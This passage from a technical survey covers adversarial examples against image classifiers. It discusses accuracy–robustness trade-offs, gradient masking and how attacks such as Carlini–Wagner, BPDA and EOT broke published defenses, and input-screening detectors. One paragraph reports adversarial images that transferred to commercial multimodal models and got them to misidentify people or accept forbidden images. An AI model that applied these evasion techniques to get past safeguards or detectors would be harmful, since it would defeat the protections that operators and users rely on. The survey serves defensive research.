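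An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 toward the wrong label. This moves the centers from 0.1 on the right side of zero to 0.1 on the wrong side, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

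No other classifier can escape the conflict. If p is the probability that the reliable feature is right, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy.

Counting cases shows why. Among 1,000 typical inputs, the reliable feature is wrong on 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right by following the weak features instead of the reliable one. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. On the other 950 inputs, they now conflict with the reliable feature, which is right. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the original ones, so it still follows the weak features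 at least 80% of the time and gets at least 760 inputs wrong. On the original 50, both kinds of features now point to the wrong label. If all 10 of the classifier's clean errors were on conflicts, it always follows the features when they agree, so it gets these 50 wrong too. That leaves at most 190 correct answers out of 1,000.

More data would not help, because the proof covers every classifier, including the best possible one. The proof assumes that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and that the budget is at least 2η.

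Real data shows some signs of the same mechanism. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a cutoff, which depended on the attacker's budget. They also found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy on digits when training images were scarce, but reduced it when they were plentiful.

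### Separation between classes in real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets do not have this conflict. They found that in the CIFAR-10 training set, even the closest two images with different labels differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one color value, while attackers are usually allowed to change each value by at most 8. An image altered within that limit is still at least 46 levels from every training image of another class, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training image would label it correctly.

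Yang and colleagues proved more generally that if all inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly under every change of size up to r. After removing a few noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels, they found that handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and a subset of ImageNet also met this condition. The toy task does not meet it, because its bell curves overlap. Its attacker can also move each weak feature by the whole distance between the two class centers.

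The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because images in a finite dataset can be far apart for reasons unrelated to their classes. When Yang and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the closest training images with different labels were still 32 levels apart, and the proof needs only 16 for a budget of 8. Yet no classifier could predict random labels on new images. The toy task would pass the same test, since by a rough calculation the closest pair with opposite labels in a sample of 50,000 inputs with 900 weak features would be about 3 apart, and 0.4 would be enough.

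Separation in a dataset therefore guarantees that a robust classifier exists for the images in it, but not one that also works on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, though they expected close pairs from different classes to be rare. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found add another difficulty, because some pictures within 8 levels of a test image look to people like another class.

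Yang and colleagues trained standard networks on data that included the test images, and the CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. This shows that such networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images, but not whether they can learn one without training on the test images.

Their better evidence against an unavoidable loss comes from comparing accuracy on training and test images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on test images. Its robust accuracy was about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. An ordinary network's clean accuracy dropped only from 100% to 93.81%. Much of the loss therefore comes from the network failing to apply what it has learned to new images, and better training can reduce it. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a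 network during training, to TRADES on the house numbers raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both improved, TRADES without dropout had not reached an unavoidable limit. But on CIFAR-10, the best TRADES model with dropout still had clean accuracy more than seven points below an ordinary network's.

The two positions are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. Yang and colleagues showed that current methods lose more accuracy than they must, which leaves open whether the loss can fall to zero. Even well-separated classes may be hard to learn robustly. For linear classifiers, *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proved that the data needed for robust accuracy can grow with the number of input values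 even when the data needed for clean accuracy does not. Nakkiran proposed another explanation for the loss, that the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust, which *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) also discusses. The gains from larger networks are consistent with this explanation.

Some designers avoid training a single model for both clean and robust accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) assigns each goal to a separate learner during training. In *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-10 model closest to the best ordinary model combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It trails the best ordinary model by 4.27 points in the ℓ∞ setting.

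### Extra computing

Counting gradients, as in the earlier estimate for seven-step training, makes an update with K steps of PGD K + 1 times as expensive as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues counted more finely, taking one run of the network on an image as the unit. An ordinary update costs about 3 units: 1 to run the network and 2 to work backward to the gradient for the weights. An attack step costs only about 2, because it needs the gradient for the image alone. For plain PGD training, this gives

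cost relative to ordinary training ≈ (2K + 3)/3

TRADES adds a few more runs because it compares two outputs. With ten steps it costs 27 units, or nine times an ordinary update.

The table sets both estimates against running times. The first three rows come from Shafahi and colleagues and the last from *Ignition Phase* (2025).

| Training | K + 1 | (2K + 3)/3 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 steps | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
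| CIFAR-100, 7 steps | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 steps | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, 20 steps | 21 | 14.3 | 6.4 |

The running time of adversarial training depends partly on how much of the hardware ordinary training already uses. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), seven-step adversarial training took roughly seven times as long as ordinary training on two graphics processors, but only about twice as long on eight.

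Designers can avoid most of this extra computation. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. It trains on each batch several times in a row, so that the perturbation can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data. With eight repeats, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy was slightly higher than with PGD (46.33% against 45.53%), and clean accuracy was slightly lower (85.96% against 87.25%). *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cut training time on CIFAR-100 from 36.63 to 15.95 minutes by training selectively, and reported higher robust accuracy than full PGD training.

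Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) gave a much higher figure in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, writing that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. The attack steps alone cannot explain this, since even a hundredfold increase would require about 150 steps per update. But the most robust models also use far more data. The Bartoldson group's record model trained on 500 million images, 50 times as many as in a conventional run of 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The attack and the TRADES loss multiply the computing by another nine, which makes it 450 times as much before counting the larger network. The higher figure is therefore plausible for a record-setting model but not for basic adversarial training.

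The computing for training is also needed once per model, although frequent retraining multiplies it. A robust network answers each query as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. The lost accuracy, which Raff and colleagues count as an ongoing drawback, affects ordinary users for as long as the model is in service, even if nobody attacks it.

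## Gradient masking: why early defenses looked strong and then failed

Adversarial training lowers accuracy and requires extra computing, and several early defenses seemed to avoid both drawbacks. The best known, defensive distillation, changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points and appeared to stop nearly every attack. It relied on an effect that *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named gradient masking. Masking keeps attacks that follow the gradient, such as FGSM and PGD, from finding an image's adversarial examples, but the model is not robust on that image because those examples still exist within the budget.

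Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model sees it. A value of 108 becomes 96. Raising the original value by one level doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising it by 8 levels, to 116, makes it round to 128. The model then sees a change of 32 levels, even though the change to the input was within the usual budget, so the defense has hidden the weakness from PGD and, for this pixel, made it worse.

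### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. It relies on the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the network's raw scores for the classes, called logits, into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_N and a constant T called the temperature,

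probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_N/T))

An ordinary classifier uses T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 but only 51.2% at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the labeled images at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
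3. Train a second network of the same design at that temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Put the second network into service with the temperature set back to 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels. For example, a badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to learn a smoother function, whose output would change little when the input changed slightly. They also showed that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities if the logits stay fixed.

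The original paper on defensive distillation tested the defense with an attack that changes a few input values by a large amount, up to 112 values per image, to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The paper also argued that an attacker who knew about the defense would have no clear way to adapt. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also resisted FGSM.

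The defense was flawed because the network learns logits about 100 times larger to give confident answers after division by 100 in training. Once the temperature is back at 1, these logits are no longer divided. If the right class leads another by 10 in an ordinary network, the other class is e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005) times as probable. In the distilled network the lead is about 1,000, and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not move the boundary between the classes, so the same inputs remain adversarial.

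In the original measurements, the distilled network's average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model, but it was a clue to gradient masking, because numbers that small are near the lower limit of what 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

### How Carlini and Wagner undid it

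Carlini and Wagner (2016) first broke defensive distillation in July 2016, the same month as the report on FGSM. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other small changes to the standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of digits and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the standard attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels.

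Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built stronger attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. Instead of the usual loss, these minimize

f(x′) = max( largest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, −κ )

where t is the class the attacker wants. With κ = 0, f is positive until class t has the highest logit, and then it is zero. The attack minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times f. Since f is a difference between logits, its gradient does not vanish when the softmax is nearly certain. A larger κ makes the attack continue until class t leads by that margin.

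Carlini and Wagner's attacks found an adversarial example for every image tested, on distilled and ordinary networks alike. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 size of the change was 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without it. On handwritten digits, it was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without it. Distillation forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not protect any of the images. Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the change required by the new attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

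Rounding to zero does not explain every failure of the older attacks. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not say why. A version of the few-pixel attack that used logits failed because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit, and distillation magnified changes in the logits of classes too improbable to affect the answer.

### Attacks from another model

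Attackers can get around masking without gradients from the defended model by making adversarial examples against another model and transferring them. Carlini and Wagner made examples against an ordinary digit network and tried them on a distilled one. With the attack's confidence parameter κ set to 40, all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all transferred at κ = 20, so distillation again made the attack harder without preventing it.

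*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* showed that examples made on a substitute model could also evade distillation. The same method could evade models made robust only to very small changes, at rates of up to 71.25%, but it stopped working against models made robust to larger changes. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that transfer can defeat any defense that interferes with the search for adversarial examples but does not correct the model's errors. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original version of distillation and attributed this to gradient masking.

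Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, compared masking with keeping a security mechanism's design secret, which computer security has long discouraged. Both make attacks harder without removing the weakness. Companies that keep a model's weights private also hide its gradients, but this doesn't stop attacks from transferring from other models either. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary PGD on public models that match images with text to produce altered images that also fooled closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks meant to make six such models misidentify people or accept forbidden images succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

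### Three ways of hiding gradients

Once researchers began routinely testing defenses with iterative attacks, new defenses appeared that seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many of these defenses masked gradients because of how they were designed. They called this special case of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients", divided it into three kinds and developed a countermeasure for each.

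Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defense, like the rounding in the earlier example, has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, has this effect. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defense to get the model's answer, but compute the gradient as if a similar, smooth function replaced the problematic step.

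If the step returns something close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker would compute the gradient at the rounded value of 96. If a higher value increased the loss, the attack would keep raising the real pixel until it passed 112 and rounded to 128. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The attacker still has to run the real defense to compute the model's output. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function for both the output and the gradient worked much less well against thermometer encoding and not at all against another defense.

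Stochastic gradients come from defenses that behave randomly. One such defense resized each image to between 299 and 330 pixels across and placed it at random in a frame of 331 pixels. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a perturbation built for one of them may fail on the next. The countermeasure, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several random draws at each step to find a perturbation that works for most combinations. The defense's designers had called an attack on a much larger set of combinations "computationally impossible", but EOT only has to sample them. It reduced accuracy from the reported 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model got the image wrong in all ten trials.

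Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long chain of computations before the model classifies the image. The gradient through the chain is a product of many factors. The product of 200 factors is less than a billionth if each is 0.9 and about 190 million if each is 1.1. PixelDefend, a purification method, creates such a chain by using an image-generating model to search near each input for a more probable image.

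The attacker can counter this with reparameterization, writing x = h(z) and searching over z instead of over all images x. The function h is chosen to produce only images the defense would leave unchanged, so the attacker can leave the defense out of the gradient. This works best against an ideal purifier. Against PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which cut accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

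Defense-GAN, a related method, replaces each input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors disrupted these examples. BPDA succeeded against the real version 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's remaining resistance therefore came from these errors.

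### The ICLR 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that were claimed to resist white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof, and tested each under the threat model stated in its paper.

| Defense | Masking | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
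| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 55% |
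| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. The new attacks fully circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, Defense-GAN. The datasets and perturbation budgets differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses. On CIFAR-10, for example, the budget was about 8/255 for most defenses but half that for cascade training.

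Athalye and colleagues attacked their own implementation of stochastic activation pruning, a defense that switches off random parts of the network. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Carlini (2020) reported a mistake in that implementation. The original attack failed against a correct version, but adding BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense was still broken. Carlini noted that the mistake could have been noticed earlier, because the implementation needed a different setting from the one in the original paper. The error was found only because both groups had published their code.

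### Why adversarial training survived

The Mądry group did not design its model to block the gradient. Iterative attacks worked normally on it and succeeded on about half the images, as the group had reported. The group had also already run the tests that reveal masking. Cascade training survived for a similar reason. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, whereas the Mądry group's method kept over 70% at the same perturbation budget.

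Adversarial training does not prevent masking by itself. Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training against an attack its designers had built for the encoded images, had a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training. One-step adversarial training collapses for the same reason. Papernot describes an adversarially trained model whose loss rose more under perturbations made for a different model than under perturbations made for the model itself.

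Adding a defense that masks gradients to an adversarially trained model does not necessarily make it more robust. PixelDefend combined with the Mądry group's adversarial training was no more robust than the training alone. Athalye and colleagues also noted that adversarial training was hard to apply to ImageNet at the time, and that training on ℓ∞ examples gave only limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

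### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack that loses to a single step has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Examples transferred from another model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
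- Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail. An attacker who can change anything can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A test might try 100,000 random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful, although it allows every change that the smaller one did.

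These signs may not reveal every case of gradient masking. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) recommends also testing with an attack that uses only the model's final answers and so needs no gradient. Its Boundary Attack found adversarial examples for distilled networks on which FGSM failed.

### Ballot readers: masking that nobody intended

Masking can also occur in models with no defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They considered an attack in which a compromised printing company prints bubbles that look empty but that the scanner reads as votes. They trained six kinds of model, from a linear classifier to large image transformers, on scanned bubbles of 40 by 50 pixels. The models were common designs, not the ones in any voting machine.

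Standard attacks failed on some classifiers. When Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. It was also zero for all 500 filled bubbles on a smaller convolutional network, but never zero on a linear classifier.

The cause was numerical precision. For one filled mark, the network's logits were 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". The softmax raises e to each of these, which gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². The probability of "blank" is then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers, and the computation returned zero. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct one:

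[1, 0] − [1, 0] = [0, 0]

Working backward through the network multiplies this zero by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so the gradient for the image is also zero. A similar mark with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 gave "blank" a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. The networks had become this confident through ordinary training on an easy task, with no change in temperature. The problem occurs with standard 32-bit numbers, and a less precise format that some graphics processors use by default can make it worse.

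Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by replacing the usual loss with the difference between the two logits, much as Carlini and Wagner had done to attack distillation. The table shows robust accuracy under the same attack with each loss. "Hard marks" means the training data also included artificial marks close to the border between blank and filled.

| Model | Loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
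|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, hard marks | Usual | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, hard marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, hard marks | Usual | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, hard marks | Logit difference | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

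Two of the warning signs appear under the usual loss. Accuracy sometimes rises with the budget, and it stays above zero at 255/255, where the attacker can turn any bubble into any other. The last two rows also show that a model can have masked gradients and still resist small changes. The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks kept 92.1% accuracy at 32/255 even under the better attack, although the changes were easy to see by then. A zero gradient therefore means the test has failed, and only a better attack can show whether the model is weak.

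An error of this kind could matter in a close election. Mahmood and colleagues considered a two-candidate race at 41.5% to 39.5%, with 12% of ballots left blank. If every ballot carried a false mark for the trailing candidate and the scanner misread one in ten, that candidate would win by about half a point, assuming that 30% of the voters whose ballots then showed two votes submitted them anyway. A model with 90% robust accuracy would therefore not be safe enough. The attack is harder on paper because printing and scanning disturb the perturbation. With a budget of 16/255, accuracy on printed blank bubbles fell to zero for the linear classifier and to 13.6% for one transformer, but stayed above 84% for the other four models.

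Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in models without a defense. The underlying problem was already known, since Croce and Hein had designed the second attack in AutoAttack for models that assign almost all the probability to one answer. Rounding can also weaken attacks in less extreme cases. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a scaling factor for the loss that minimizes rounding errors. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using it were stronger than those using the usual loss, Carlini and Wagner's loss or the ratio in AutoAttack. Rounding errors may therefore have made some published figures for robust accuracy slightly too high.

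## Admission control: screening inputs and outputs

A classifier normally has to give an answer for every input. Papernot gives the example of an insurer's model that sorts people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The model still assigns someone whose medical records fit none of these groups to one of them. Adversarial training is meant to make the classifier's answer correct, whereas admission control allows the system to give no answer.

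In 2018, Papernot defined admission control as running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its output cannot yet affect anything, and then deciding whether to release the input-output pair. Admission control judges the input and output together because each can look harmless alone. For example, a photo of a panda and the answer "gibbon" are each unremarkable, but the combination is suspicious. The filters that companies put around language models work similarly.

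### The reference monitor

Admission control comes from the reference monitor, the part of a traditional computer system that checks every request for a protected resource. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor identifies the user and checks whether they have permission. In machine learning, the requests are queries and the resource is the model or its predictions. Papernot proposes that the monitor refuse adversarial examples, as well as queries that an attacker sends to copy the model in preparation for an attack.

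A file system can control access by identity because users log in and an administrator has listed what each may do. Many machine-learning services barely check identity, since anyone can use a search engine or send mail to a spam filter. Even a trusted source can deliver an adversarial example, as when a car's own camera films a road sign with stickers on it. So the monitor has to check the inputs and outputs themselves, without a list of which ones to allow. Papernot points out that nobody knows how to specify precisely what a model should accept, because the distribution of legitimate inputs is unknown. Detectors therefore rely on a measurable sign that something is wrong.

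### Access control, purification and adversarial training

Access control, which limits who may send queries, is sometimes enough. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research institute, advises in its introduction *Defense game* that if only trusted employees use a system, the effort may be better spent on network security. Papernot suggests using access control to choose the model, sending untrusted queries to a robust model and trusted ones to a more accurate model.

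Purification alters the input before the model classifies it. It assumes that natural images occupy a small region among all possible arrangements of pixels, and that a perturbation pushes an image slightly out of this region. Purifiers such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are designed to move the image back. If this fails, the system gives a wrong answer without warning. Purification also alters legitimate images. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) replaced each pixel of CIFAR-10 images with the median of a 2×2 block. This raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 2.27% to 77.27%, but lowered accuracy on legitimate images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

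Some systems both reject and purify. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) describes MagNet, which uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce normal images. If an autoencoder reproduces an image badly, MagNet rejects it as abnormal. For other images, it classifies the reproduction instead of the original. Sources differ on how to categorize purification. The Lamarr Institute groups it with detection, while *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) groups it with adversarial training under "model hardening".

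Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so designers can combine it with screening or purification. Xu and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained with the Mądry group's method, using a budget of 0.4 where training had used 0.3. Its accuracy under attack was 14.84%. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification raised accuracy to 94.21%, compared with 87.60% for an ordinary model with the same rounding. However, the attacks did not account for the rounding, which is a standard way of masking gradients.

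### Confidence thresholds

The simplest screen releases an answer only if the model's highest probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. Suppose a model with two classes produces logits of 5 and 3. The softmax gives the first class a probability of 88%, so the system withholds the answer. But an attacker can keep changing the image until the gap between the logits is 6 instead of 2, which raises the probability to 99.8%, and the answer passes. The constant κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack sets this gap.

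Attackers can easily inflate confidence because it measures only how far one class is ahead of the others, not whether the input resembles the training data. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce confident errors, since a threshold would easily have caught low-confidence ones. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 92.15% on legitimate images and 97.90% on examples from one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 43.29% on examples from an attack that changes a few pixels. A confidence threshold therefore stops careless attackers and makes attacks harder for the rest.

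### Trained detectors

Another approach is to train a second network to recognize adversarial examples. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built such a detector in four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Generate adversarial examples against it.
3. Attach a small network to one of its middle layers, and train this network to tell genuine images from altered ones.
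4. In service, reject any input that the small network labels as altered.

Freezing the classifier preserves its answers on every input the detector lets through. Some designers instead add an "adversarial" class to the classifier, but according to Xu and colleagues, this makes it less accurate on legitimate inputs.

However, the detector learns from particular attacks. Metzen and colleagues found that it also recognized similar and weaker ones, so stronger ones may still evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) confirmed that the design caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best detector the study trained caught 81% of examples but also rejected 28% of legitimate images.

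### Feature squeezing

The detector of Xu and colleagues needs no adversarial examples for training. It compares the model's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability of each class.
2. Make simplified copies. For CIFAR-10, one copy has 32 levels per color instead of 256, one has the two-by-two median filter, and one averages similar patches from different parts of the image.
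3. Run the model on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
5. Reject the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model gives an image 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog", but gives one simplified copy 10% and 90%. Each score differs by 0.85, for a total of 1.70. This exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector rejects the image. If the copy gets 90% and 10% instead, the total is only 0.10. The method relies on the perturbation being delicate enough that simplifying the image destroys it but leaves the object recognizable.

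Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of legitimate images exceeded it. They then tested the detector on new images.

| Dataset | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The detector did worst against the oldest attack, FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it caught nearly all examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only 20.8% of those from FGSM. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense could therefore have evaded it most of the time with this crude method. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger perturbations survive the simplification. The detector also requires more computation, since the model must run four times per image, once on the original and once on each of three simplified copies.

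### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for a better measure of confidence in the training data. Their method assumes that if an answer is right, the network should process the input much as it processes training images of that class, at every layer. It works as follows:

1. Record the output of each layer for every training image.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the 75 training images with the most similar outputs and note their labels.
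3. For each possible answer, count the neighbors, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, several hundred labeled images that the network did not train on. The score of an answer is the share of calibration images whose counts are at least as high.
5. Choose the answer with the highest score. That score is its credibility, and the system can reject the input if it is too low.

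For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbors in all. A clearly written 7 might have 20 neighbors with other labels. If 450 of 750 calibration images have at least 20 such neighbors, the 7's credibility is 60%. If an attacker alters the 7 so that the network calls it a 3, the neighbors at the first two layers may still be 7s while those at the last two are 3s, because a small perturbation grows as it passes through the layers. Then 150 neighbors have labels other than 3. If only 15 calibration images have at least that many neighbors with other labels, the credibility of the answer "3" is 2%.

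The method hardly affected clean accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. It was also better than the softmax at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel showed CIFAR-10 pictures to a network that reads house numbers, the softmax gave an average confidence of 52%, while the method gave a credibility of 15%.

Results on adversarial examples depended on the attack. Accuracy rose from 0.7% to 94.4% on digits altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it rose only to 16.8% on digits altered with an iterative version of FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with κ = 0, so it stopped as soon as the wrong class was ahead. This kept the changes small, and small changes like these are easy to undo.

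For the remaining errors, the system has to rely on low credibility. Most adversarial traffic signs scored below 50%, but a threshold of 50% would reject up to about half of legitimate inputs. By construction, about 5% of calibration images have counts high enough to score below 5%, so a threshold of 5% rejects up to about 5% of legitimate inputs. The defense therefore depends on how many attacks score below 1% or so. With 750 calibration images, the score changes in steps of about 0.13%.

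Searching the training data for every query is also slow. Crecchi and colleagues replaced the stored examples in several related detectors with a smaller set of learned reference points. The detectors then needed up to 73 times fewer points on handwritten digits and up to 50 times fewer on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy.

### A detector with a guarantee

All the detection rates so far come from attacks that ignored the detector, and attackers who took the detector into account have defeated most designs of this kind. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a detector whose guarantee covers every attack within a stated ℓ2 budget ε.

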